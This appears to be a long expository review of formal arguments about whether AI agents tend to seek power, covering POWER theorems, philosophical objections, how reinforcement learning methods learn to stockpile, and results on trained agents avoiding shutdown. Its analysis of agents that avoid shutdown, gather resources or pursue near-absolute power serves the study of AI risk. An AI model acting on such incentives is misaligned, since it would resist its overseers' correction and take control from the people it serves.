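Optimal agents do not always tend to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two states. From the first it can reach any of three endings, and from the second only two of them. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the first state has POWER 3/4 and the second 2/3, which are the average best of three draws and of two. But the first state is the better choice for only a third of reward functions. For the other two-thirds, the agent can reach the best ending through either state, and going through the first takes longer.

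Fetching a resource can be a detour in the same way. Suppose an agent can start two jobs with its bare hands and needs a tool only for a third. Having the tool raises the agent's average prospects across all three jobs, but fetching it delays the other two. POWER depends on how much an option adds on average, while the chance that an action is optimal depends on how often the agent needs the option it provides.

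The paper's claim about accumulating resources is a conjecture that Turner and colleagues extrapolate from the shutdown result. They write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. They also caution that their results don't prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power.

It isn't obvious how to prove the conjecture. A proof would have to show that an agent with a larger stock has a copy of the options it would have with a smaller one, plus others. In the crafting game, the natural approach is to pair each state with the one that has an extra log. But the state with one log would then need two partners, the state with none and the state with two, and the theorems allow only one. Average reward causes a different problem. If an agent that spends freely can always rebuild its stock later, spending and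 saving lead to the same long-run endings, so Theorem 6.13 gives no reason to expect one over the other. The theorems fit better when the agent has only one chance to collect a resource, such as a key that it must take now or never.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that counting options can also favor harmless behavior. He replaces the dead end in the graph with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and each state stands for a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either pair of rooms. Proposition 6.9 then implies that going to Dreamland is optimal at least as often as going left or right.

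Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, the agent can stay in any of them, and all rewards are independent and uniform as before. An agent that maximizes its average reward would enter Dreamland under 97% of reward functions, compared with 24% for the single dead end.

Thorstad sees two possible replies. A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then telling agents about Dreamland would be an easy solution to the danger. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second reply, but it abandons the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. If a hundred ways of counting sheep are one option, someone has to decide when two states are different enough to count separately, and the theorems include no rule for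 this.

The proofs are correct for whatever graph one starts with, but the objection shows how much their conclusions depend on that choice. Likewise, a resource such as money may open a thousand options or only one, depending on whether one models each possible purchase as a separate state with its own reward.

### Rearranged rewards and actual agents

Thorstad also objects that an agent maximizes its own reward function, not rearrangements of it. In his example, an agent values the dead end at 3, A and B at 2, C and D at 1, and the remaining states at 0, so it would choose to shut itself down. Swapping the rewards of the dead end and D would make it go right instead, and swapping those of the dead end and A would make it go left. The original agent would still shut itself down, even though, by long-run average reward, shutdown is the sole best choice under only 19% of the rearrangements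 of these eight numbers and ties for best under another 9%.

The count could still matter if the agent might easily have had one of the rearranged reward functions. Thorstad doubts that this is generally true. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options makes three-quarters of the rearrangements favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent agent with a reasonable capacity for learning values would be in a similar position.

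This analogy depends on the disputed assumption that the agent has learned values well. It also has little bearing on a game-playing program whose designers wrote its reward by hand, where the relevant question is which rewards designers tend to write. Turner and colleagues raise this issue in a footnote, noting that their vote gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some may be much more likely than others. They later note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, and they don't estimate how hard.

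In an online discussion, Turner gave another reason for concern, based on the kind of rewards people write. These are usually simple, add up over time and depend on what the agent can observe. Such a reward tends to offer a way to earn points repeatedly, and an agent that stays in operation can keep earning them for longer. He therefore expects these rewards to favour seeking power more often than goals in general do. If goals could rank whole histories of the universe in any way, he suspects that instrumental convergence might not occur, since any behaviour would be the best way of pursuing some goal.

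Turner's argument gives more direct support to the claim that agents avoid shutdown than to the claim that they gather resources. In the crafting game, the reward for resting is simple and can be earned repeatedly, but it gives the agent no reason to chop wood. Extending the argument to resources would also require showing that the usual ways of earning points work better with more resources. That seems likely for many commercial tasks, but nobody in this exchange has counted how many.

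Turner now criticizes the 2021 paper more strongly than many of its opponents do. In *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a post about a follow-up paper that covers other ways of making decisions, he calls the focus on optimal policies "a red herring for alignment". He also faults the 2021 paper for treating reward as a trained agent's goal.

### An agent with random desires

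Two philosophers have examined the idea without using reinforcement learning. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He represents her desires by a function that assigns a random number to every world, meaning every complete way things could turn out. The numbers are independent of each other and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. He then asks which acts Sia would choose if she were ideally rational.

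In a one-off choice between two acts, he proves that the odds are exactly even. Write P(w) for the probability that the first act leads to world w, Q(w) for the same probability under the second act, and D(w) for how well w satisfies Sia's desires. She prefers the first act if the sum of

(P(w) − Q(w)) × D(w)

over all worlds is positive. The differences P(w) − Q(w) add up to zero, so the common average of the desires cancels out. The sum that remains is as likely to be positive as negative. This is true even if the first act would make Sia enormously rich and the second would leave her with nothing.

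Wealth makes no difference in a one-off choice because Sia has no later decision in which to use the money, and each act has fixed chances of reaching various worlds. When there are later decisions, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that give Sia more choices. For example, if one act leads to a single world and another lets her choose between two, the second is better two-thirds of the time. The same arithmetic favours the larger set of endings in Theorem 6.13.

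He finds that Sia is also biased towards preserving her present desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible results is an average over many random desires, so it is rarely very high or very low, while the value of an act with only one possible result is more often at one extreme. Suppose Sia can choose between one act with a certain result and two that are each an even gamble between two worlds, and no world can result from more than one act. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she picks the certain one about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if she chose at random.

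Gallow calls this kind of effect a bias, meaning that an act has a probability above 1/n when there are n acts to choose from. He was asked whether a preference for leaving less to chance would lead Sia to eliminate other agents, since they make the world harder to predict. He replied that even if it did, we should still assign a very low probability to her doing so. He also argues that we should not give better than even odds that Sia will pursue survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay her.

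Readers have objected that resources matter because they give an agent more control later, so the bias towards having more choices should extend to having more resources. Gallow accepts that having more choices and having more resources may overlap in particular decisions, but he denies that they are the same, because a larger set of choices takes longer to consider and can provoke resentment and competition. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

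Much of this disagreement is about which decisions Sia would face. Gallow has a natural way to assign probabilities to desires but knows of none for decisions, so he has to choose his examples. His third bias could favour gathering quite strongly if most of an agent's important decisions come in long sequences and money is useful at many of the later steps, but it would not if the decisions are mostly like fetching milk.

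### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney agrees with Gallow and Thorstad that nobody had yet formalized the general claim satisfactorily, but he thinks it contains some truth. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and it maximizes the expected utility of that outcome. The agent's goals are random. He assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as its rearrangements, that every region of possible utility functions has positive probability, and that the chance of all outcomes having the same utility is zero. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

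He distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose the agent has to choose between two positions, one ranked above the other by some measure. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets his assumptions.

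For Tarsney, an agent's power in a given position consists of the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He compares positions in four ways:

| What the more powerful position offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on it in any direction | Absolute |
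| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to improve in any direction | Strict |

The absolute case comes closest to the usual claim about resources. If money or computing power lets an agent make whichever outcome it prefers more likely, then every agent with goals of this kind wants more of it. Such an agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain more resources.

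Gathering resources usually takes time or effort, though, and Tarsney accepts that his first two comparisons can rarely if ever be used to rank real choices, because most real choices involve trade-offs.

The relabelled comparisons cover more cases but give weaker results, as one of his examples shows. Going up gives a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, a 1/3 chance of the second and a 1/6 chance of the third. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries. One swaps the chances of the first two outcomes, and the other moves even more probability from the first outcome to the second. Going down therefore gives the agent a relabelled copy of the lottery it would get by going up, plus an extra option. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down. Since these preferences are equally likely, the extra option doesn't make the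 agent more likely to go down.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one disaster and 1 to everything else gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to a single outcome and 0 to everything else gets 1/9 in the first and 3/12 in the second. The first agent prefers being able to rule out an outcome, the second prefers being able to make one more likely, and Tarsney's assumptions don't make either kind of agent more common. Anyone who claims that agents tend to seek resources therefore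 needs to specify which resources, and something about the agents' goals.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has higher expected utility for any agent, and being very close to absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose an agent's best outcome has utility 1, its worst has utility 0, and failing in an attempt to gain absolute power would bring the worst. The agent makes the attempt whenever its chance of success is greater than its expected utility without trying. An agent that expects 0.5 without trying needs a better than 50% chance of success, and one that expects 0.95 needs a better than 95% chance.

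This makes the prediction much stronger for an agent that could realistically come close to controlling everything than for one that lives among rivals of similar strength. Tarsney thinks that among such rivals, seeking power will often carry great risks and rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once they want different toppings and stop giving way, one person's power has to come at least partly at the others' expense.

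## How do different training methods find out that stockpiling pays?

The theorems in the last section describe agents that already follow the best policy. A learning agent usually starts with a nearly random policy, and it has to discover the benefit of gathering resources solely from the rewards it happens to receive.

A task with one decision is enough to show how agents learn to stockpile. The agent can cash in at once for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or it can gather, which earns nothing, and then cash in for 3 on the next step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, gathering first gives a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so it is the better choice. The numbers are invented, but the update rules below are standard.

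### Learning the value of each action

Q-learning keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, for every action in every state. It is an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the agent corrects the estimate for the action it just took:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

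The step size α sets how far each correction goes. With α = 0.5 and every estimate starting at 0, three episodes change the estimates as follows:

| Episode | Gather at the start | Cash in at the start | Cash in after gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: gather, then cash in | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2: cash in | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3: gather, then cash in | 0.675 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

The first episode earns 3 points, but the estimate for gathering stays at 0 because the estimate for the next state is still 0 when the agent gathers. In the third episode, gathering leads to a state with an estimate of 1.5, so the estimate for gathering rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.675, already above the 0.5 for cashing in. If the agent keeps trying both actions, the estimates approach 2.7 for gathering and 1 for cashing in.

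At γ = 0.3, the estimate for gathering approaches only 0.9, and the agent settles on cashing in, which is the best policy when it discounts so heavily.

### Adjusting the probabilities directly

Policy gradient methods skip the table of estimates and adjust the probability of each action. Suppose the agent gathers with probability p, and a single parameter θ controls p through the usual formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the agent always cashes in after gathering, its average return is 2.7p + (1 − p). The push on θ is the rate at which this average rises as θ rises:

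push towards gathering = p(1 − p)(2.7 − 1)

The push is 0.425 when the agent gathers in half of its episodes, but only 0.0017 when it gathers in one of every thousand, although gathering is worth the same in both cases. With a step size of 1, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes eight updates, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 600.

Those figures assume that the agent can calculate its average return exactly, but it has to estimate the push from the episodes it plays. In the simplest version, each episode makes the chosen action more likely in proportion to the return that followed. At p = 0.001, θ rises by about 2.7 after an episode in which the agent gathers and falls by 0.001 after one in which it cashes in. On average, the rare large increases outweigh the many small decreases. But an agent that plays 500 episodes has about a 60% chance of never gathering, and then every update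 goes slightly the wrong way. Whether the agent discovers gathering therefore often depends on exploration, its readiness to try actions that don't currently look best.

Even full information doesn't guarantee quick learning. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, study this kind of method on a chain of states with delayed rewards and at most three actions per state. Their agent calculates every average exactly, begins with all actions equally likely, and is equally likely to start in any state. Yet the number of updates a main state needs to get close to its best value grows roughly as the 1.5th power of the number needed two states earlier in the chain. Leaving out constants, if the first state takes 1,000 updates, the third takes about 32,000 and the fifth about 5.6 million.

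This chain is a worst case, designed to make the plain method fail. Natural policy gradient, a variant that underlies popular algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), has a much better guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of states. Still, the result means that an agent's failure to gather resources is weak evidence that gathering wouldn't increase its reward.

### Evolution and planning

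Evolution strategies use only the total score from each episode, without assigning credit to individual actions. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues add random noise to a neural network's parameters, run an episode with each altered copy, and move the parameters towards the alterations that scored better.

In the gathering task, suppose the agent has one parameter, currently −1, and gathers only if the parameter is above 0. Adding 1.5 produces a copy that gathers and scores 3, while subtracting 1.5 produces one that cashes in and scores 1, so the parameter moves up. If the alterations are only 0.5, both copies cash in and score 1, and the parameter doesn't move. This method also needs exploration, but gets it by varying the agent's parameters rather than its individual actions. Salimans and colleagues found too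 little exploration in some Atari games, where randomly altered networks tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen. They fixed this by changing how the network processes its inputs.

The scores in this example are undiscounted because evolution strategies don't need a discount factor. Engineers who use policy gradients often discount rewards to reduce noise. Salimans and colleagues point out that this biases learning when actions have long-lasting effects, as gathering usually does. If an engineer set γ = 0.3 only to make training more stable, a Q-learning agent would cash in for a score of 1, while evolution strategies could still produce an agent that gathers and scores 3.

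An agent can also learn a model of what its actions lead to and use it to compare plans. In the gathering task, one episode of each kind could be enough. Once the model predicts that gathering leads to a stock and that the stock can be exchanged for 3, an agent that looks two steps ahead values gathering at 2.7 and the alternative at 1, without any more trials. An agent that looks only one step ahead values gathering at 0, unless it also has an estimate of what the stock is worth.

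The model doesn't have to represent the stock in a form that a person would recognize. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, whose model is trained only to predict rewards, values and the policy, so its internal state doesn't have to match the real state of the game. As *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains, MuZero searches through possible sequences of actions both to choose its next move and to produce training targets for its policy. The policy therefore learns to favour gathering if the search does.

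In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train an agent, Dreamer, that improves its policy on 16-step sequences predicted by its world model. A second network estimates the value of whatever comes after those steps. They tested Dreamer in the video game Minecraft, where a player has to work through a sequence of 12 items, gathering materials and crafting tools, to obtain a diamond. All their Dreamer agents found diamonds within 100 million steps. Several other algorithms got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

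Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 2,000 steps away (100 seconds of play) counts for less than 0.3% of its full value. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to reach a diamond, so Dreamer could hardly have learned to collect its first materials from the diamond reward alone. It must have relied on the sparse rewards the task gives along the way.

| Method | What it adjusts | Why it favours gathering in the example | What can prevent this |
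|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Estimated return of each action | The estimate approaches 2.7, against 1 | The reward hasn't been passed back yet |
| Policy gradient | Probability of each action | Higher returns follow gathering | The agent almost never gathers |
| Evolution strategies | Parameters of the whole policy | Copies that gather score 3, against 1 | No altered copy gathers |
| Planning with a learned model | Predictions, and plans based on them | The best predicted plan starts with gathering | The model is wrong or the plan too short |

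All four methods favour gathering because it raises the return. None of them needs a concept of a resource.

### When selection rewards patience

The discount factor in an agent's update rule doesn't always determine how patiently the agent behaves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game where an agent can give up half a point now to gain one point on the next step. They set the discount factor, γ, to 0, so each agent learned only from its immediate reward and had no apparent reason to invest, and policy gradient agents almost never did.

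The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to invest even though γ was still 0. Agents that had been investing were collecting the benefits when scores were compared, so the procedure copied them.

Even without a population, Q-learning with γ = 0 produced an agent that invested about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. This happened because the agent usually repeated its previous action. It earned 0 points a step during a streak of investing and lost half a point a step during a streak of not investing, so investing looked better than its immediate effect justified.

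In this game, as in gathering, an agent can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, although there is nothing to stockpile. An engineer who trains several agents and keeps the one with the highest total score applies a mild form of the same selection. Making each agent short-sighted may therefore not be enough to prevent gathering.

### Long delays

Linking an action to its distant consequences is called the credit assignment problem. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) note that most decision problems take a long time to complete and give late feedback, with little indication of which actions caused it. Credit is especially hard to assign to gathering because gathering benefits the agent only when it uses what it has gathered.

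Suppose gathering takes ten steps instead of one, with nothing to decide in between. It still returns slightly more than cashing in at once (0.9¹⁰ × 3 = 1.05 against 1). But basic Q-learning passes the reward back only one state per episode, and with α = 0.5 each update moves an estimate only halfway to its target. The estimate for starting to gather is still 0 after ten gathering episodes and only 0.0005 after eleven. It takes 31 gathering episodes to exceed 1, compared with three in the original task. If the agent prefers cashing in and gathers only once in every 20 episodes, that will take about 620 episodes in all.

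The agent could instead learn from the return of the whole episode, which is called Monte Carlo learning. The reward then immediately affects the estimated value of the first action, but so does everything else that happened in the episode. Suppose unrelated events add or subtract 10 points at random in each episode of the original task. Even after 100 episodes of gathering and 100 of cashing in, there is about an 11% chance that cashing in has the higher average return.

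Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that both approaches can become much worse as delays grow. The number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the delay in methods that pass estimates back from state to state, and so can the number of states that a delayed reward affects in Monte Carlo learning.

Their remedy is to train a network to predict an episode's total return from the steps so far, and to reward each step by how much it changes the prediction. In the gathering task, without discounting, a good prediction would jump to 3 as soon as the agent gathered, so the agent would get the credit at that step and nothing more for cashing in. They prove that redistributing rewards in this way leaves the optimal policies unchanged. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, their method learned exponentially faster than several established ones. Better credit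 assignment of this kind lets agents discover benefits that would otherwise come too late to influence them, though it doesn't make gathering more valuable.

### Many tasks with the same first step

Training on many tasks can strengthen whatever behavior the tasks have in common. Suppose an agent trains on three tasks, and in each it can either take 1 point immediately or gather resources and make a tool. Earning 3 points always requires gathering first, but the tool that earns them is a fishing rod in one task, a pickaxe in another and a ladder in the third.

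The three tasks share some parameters. If an agent that has gathered picks each tool a third of the time, the fishing-rod task pushes the shared preference for rods up by 2/3 and the other two tasks each push it down by 1/3, so these pushes cancel. The pushes on gathering add up because they all have the same sign.

At first, the pushes add up to a push against gathering. While the agent picks tools at random, a stock is worth one point on average, or 0.9 after discounting for the delay, which is less than the agent gets by cashing in. The pushes favor gathering once the agent picks the right tool more than 37% of the time, which requires it to tell the tasks apart. So even a resource that helps with every task may not seem worth gathering to an agent that hasn't learned to use it.

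Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, built an agent that explicitly shares what it learns across tasks. In their crafting game, making planks and making sticks both begin with getting wood. The agent has a separate small network for each such step and reuses it in every task that includes the step. The update for the wood-getting network is the sum of the updates from all those tasks. The agent earns a reward only for completing a whole task, and an agent that starts at random and trains on a single task of four or five steps essentially never earns one. The researchers therefore began with short tasks and added longer ones as the agent improved.

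This agent completed 89% of the crafting tasks, compared with 44% when a separate policy learned each task. It also completed 77% of attempts at two tasks it had never practised.

The researchers told the agent which steps each task required and in what order, so these results don't show that agents find the common step unaided. A single network that received the same information and trained on all the tasks completed only 49% of them and succeeded in 1% of attempts at the new ones, so sharing a network was not enough by itself. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) also relies on human guidance. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learns 20 Minecraft tasks from recorded play, then follows a fixed sequence of task prompts towards a diamond.

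Training on other tasks can also help with exploration. If training on an easy task raises the shared probability of gathering from 0.001 to 0.5, the push towards gathering in a harder task grows 250-fold, from 0.0017 to 0.425.

*Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect for simple exploration, in which an agent mostly follows its current policy but occasionally acts at random. In the paper's example, the agent starts at one end of a long hallway and can move forward or back. If the only reward is at the far end, the difficulty of finding it grows exponentially with the length of the hallway. An agent that moves at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of walking 20 steps straight to the end.

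If there are also tasks with goals at every point along the hallway, an agent that has learned to reach the 19th goal can reach the 20th by following the same policy and taking one lucky extra step. With the exploration rates in the paper, this happens about once in 420 attempts. The number of rounds needed to learn all the goals then grows only polynomially with the hallway's length.

This depends on having tasks that range from easy to hard. Fifty tasks that all require the same long preparation before any reward would be like 50 goals at the far end of the hallway. Adding tasks that need only a little of the resource can help the agent learn to collect some before it has to collect a lot.

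Training on several tasks doesn't necessarily reinforce gathering more than training on one. If three tasks that reward gathering split a fixed number of episodes equally, together they reinforce it about as much as one such task would with all the episodes. But with three tasks, much of the rest of what the agent learns varies from task to task.

Shared training can also spread gathering to tasks where it doesn't help. Suppose gathering is worth 2.7 in eight tasks out of ten and nothing in the other two, while cashing in is always worth 1. The average advantage of gathering is 0.8 × 1.7 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.16, so an agent that can't tell the tasks apart will learn to gather in all ten. If it can tell them apart, it can learn to cash in on the other two, given enough practice on them.

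Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a more extreme outcome, in which agents trained on a broad range of tasks develop learned objectives. These might include staying alive and gaining resources, because both improved performance during training. Turner calls his scenarios "implausibly specific" and expects they probably won't happen in detail. The arithmetic above supports only the first part of this scenario, that training on a broad range of tasks can reinforce gathering. It doesn't show that an agent would come to pursue resources for their own sake, or keep gathering them once they had no use.

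### When training gives no reason to gather

If an episode ends before the agent can use its stock, gathering brings no reward. With a limit of one step in the original task, gathering is worth 0 and cashing in is worth 1, so all four methods will favour cashing in if they learn the task correctly. Engineers sometimes limit episode length for practical reasons. Salimans and colleagues cap it so that processors don't sit idle while a few long episodes finish, and they adjust the cap during training. If a policy's gathering would bring reward only after the cap, it adds nothing to the policy's score.

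Resetting the stock between tasks removes only the reason to save for later tasks. An agent that starts each task with an empty pack can still learn to gather for the task at hand. Even if the stock carries over, an agent that learns only from the current episode's return gets no credit for what it leaves behind. Selection over several episodes, as in population-based training, could supply that credit.

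Krueger and colleagues tested a way to stop agents from investing under population-based training. They moved the agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's investment went to the next agent to arrive. Investment fell to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although small populations with very frequent selection still invested up to 20% of the time. The method didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommendation system.

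Finally, the reward may not depend on the stock. If cashing in gives 1 point whether or not the agent has gathered, then gathering first is worth only 0.9 at γ = 0.9 because it delays the reward. At p = 0.5 the push is 0.25 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.025, and the agent slowly learns not to gather. Without discounting, the average push is 0, so how much the agent gathers depends on chance and on what it learned before.

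## Do the proofs extend to trained, imperfect agents?

Some of the learning agents in the last section never discovered gathering, even where it was the best policy. Theorems about optimal policies don't directly apply to these agents. Turner and colleagues expected future work to extend their theory to learned policies, and Turner made the first attempt with Prasad Tadepalli. Their 2022 paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, drops the assumption that agents choose optimally.

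### Retargetability

The paper replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its inputs, such as the reward function, can steer it from one set of outcomes to another.

In the paper's simplest example, a game of Pac-Man can end with the player being killed by a ghost, surviving to reach a cherry, or surviving to reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. An agent that picks the highest-scoring ending dies in the two cases where death scores 10 and survives in the other four.

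Let θ stand for one assignment of scores, p(A | θ) for the probability that the agent dies and p(B | θ) for the probability that it survives. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ of the scores such that, for every θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ),

where φθ means the scores after the rearrangement. For the agent that picks the highest score, swapping the scores of death and the cherry works. Whenever death had the 10, the cherry now has it.

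At least as many assignments then favour survival as favour death, because φ pairs each assignment that favours death with its own assignment that favours survival. The proof for optimal agents uses the same pairing argument.

A second swap, between death and the apple, gives a stronger result. The first swap turns the two assignments that favour death into two that favour the cherry, and the second turns them into two different ones that favour the apple. In general, if n rearrangements each redirect the agent from A to B, and no two ever produce the same assignment, at least n times as many assignments favour B as favour A. Turner and colleagues had conjectured that if going right leads to 500 times as many options, going right should be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli prove this under symmetry conditions like those of the earlier theorems.

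The agent doesn't have to choose well. Here are several procedures applied to the same six assignments:

| How the agent picks an ending | Death likelier | Survival likelier | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random, with high scores exponentially likelier | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The better of two random draws | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random among scores of at least 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
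| At random, ignoring scores | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always death | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the agent that always picks death fails the condition, because no rearrangement changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli also cover quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options. More generally, their theorem holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected scores of its options, as long as the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one.

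An agent that tries to get the lowest score survives as often as one that tries to get the highest, because there are two ways to survive and only one to die. Survival therefore doesn't show that the agent is skilled or has any interest in surviving. The result also assumes that the agent chooses among outcomes. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination, and an untrained agent mostly takes random actions rather than pursuing a random outcome.

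### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to a larger world, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player starts on a platform and has five actions: up, down (descending a ladder), left, right and jump.

Suppose first that each opening action has its own reward. If an agent takes the action with the highest reward, rearranging the rewards can redirect it from "down" to any of the other four actions. At least four times as many rearrangements therefore lead it to choose one of those four as lead it to choose "down". The same holds for a simple learning program that tries the actions, estimates their rewards and then picks the one with the highest estimate.

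Now suppose that every first action except going down leads to death. By the same counting argument, most rearrangements of the rewards send the agent to its death if the rewards are attached to actions, but down the ladder if they are attached to the places where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

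The next example is an agent that maximizes the reward assigned to the screen at step 1,000. Leaving the first room makes far more screens possible, with different rooms, scores and collections of items. If there were 1,000 times as many possible screens outside the room as inside it, at least 1,000 times as many rearrangements of the rewards would favour leaving as staying.

No practical training method searches all these possibilities, so their last example is a reinforcement learning algorithm that gets a fixed reward for each item the player holds at the end. The deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. Changing the value of a sword it never finds can't affect what it learns, so DQN is not retargetable here. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it still stayed in the first room, that would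 be because a key was worth more than a sword, so swapping the two values would send it out to get the sword.

This is close to gathering resources, but the sword is a terminal goal here because the reward function counts items. The example shows that better exploration makes an agent easier to redirect, not that the agent builds up a stock for later use.

### Which training methods qualify?

The claim that agents seek power "regardless of training method" can therefore mean only that many different methods meet the condition. For each method that does, at least as many rearrangements of its input make the larger set of outcomes more likely as make the smaller set more likely. A method does not meet the condition if its result is fixed in advance, or if it explores too little to find the alternative.

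In the gathering task from the last section, for example, an agent that almost never gathers at first will probably not try it even once in a short training run. Moving the larger reward from one action to the other doesn't affect such a run. Cashing in is therefore the more likely result under either reward, so this training process isn't retargetable towards gathering.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because a generally useful method must be able to train agents for many tasks. That seems reasonable, and it means the theory should apply more to strong methods than to weak ones. In 2022 they thought reinforcement learning agents weren't yet dangerous, because the agents couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. But their argument about practical training is partly informal, and they present the step to advanced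 agents as speculation.

Retargetability doesn't answer Thorstad's objection that an agent maximizes its own reward function, not rearrangements of it.

### Goals that fit the training

A rearranged reward may also conflict with what the agent learned to do. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour in training. This training-compatible goal set contains all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited during training.

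Their example is CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

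Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the agent enters a state it never saw in training, where one action shuts it down. Shutdown gives its reward once. The other actions lead to new states that the agent can visit repeatedly. No reward is negative.

Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to a room. Suppose V is 3, shutdown is worth 5 and each visit to the room is worth 1. The agent does better to shut down, because the visits are worth only 3 in total. If we swap the two rewards, the room is worth 15 in total and shutdown only 1. Whenever V is greater than 1 and shutdown is best, swapping the rewards makes the room best instead. This is because shutdown can be best only if its reward is higher than the room's, and after the swap the agent can collect that higher reward more than once.

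The agent visited none of these states in training, so Krakovna and Kramar argue that the new reward function fits its training just as well as the old one. If n rooms meet the condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% with nine rooms (leaving ties aside). More rooms meet the condition when the agent is more patient. At γ = 0.9, a room where the agent can stay forever qualifies if it can be reached within 22 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the limit is 459 steps.

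This result depends on the agent being unable to return from the new state to any state it saw in training. The argument also seems to require that the agent couldn't have reached the new rooms from its training states, since otherwise making a room more valuable might change which action was best during training. Shutdown must also be new, because if the developers had included it in training, its reward would no longer be free to vary.

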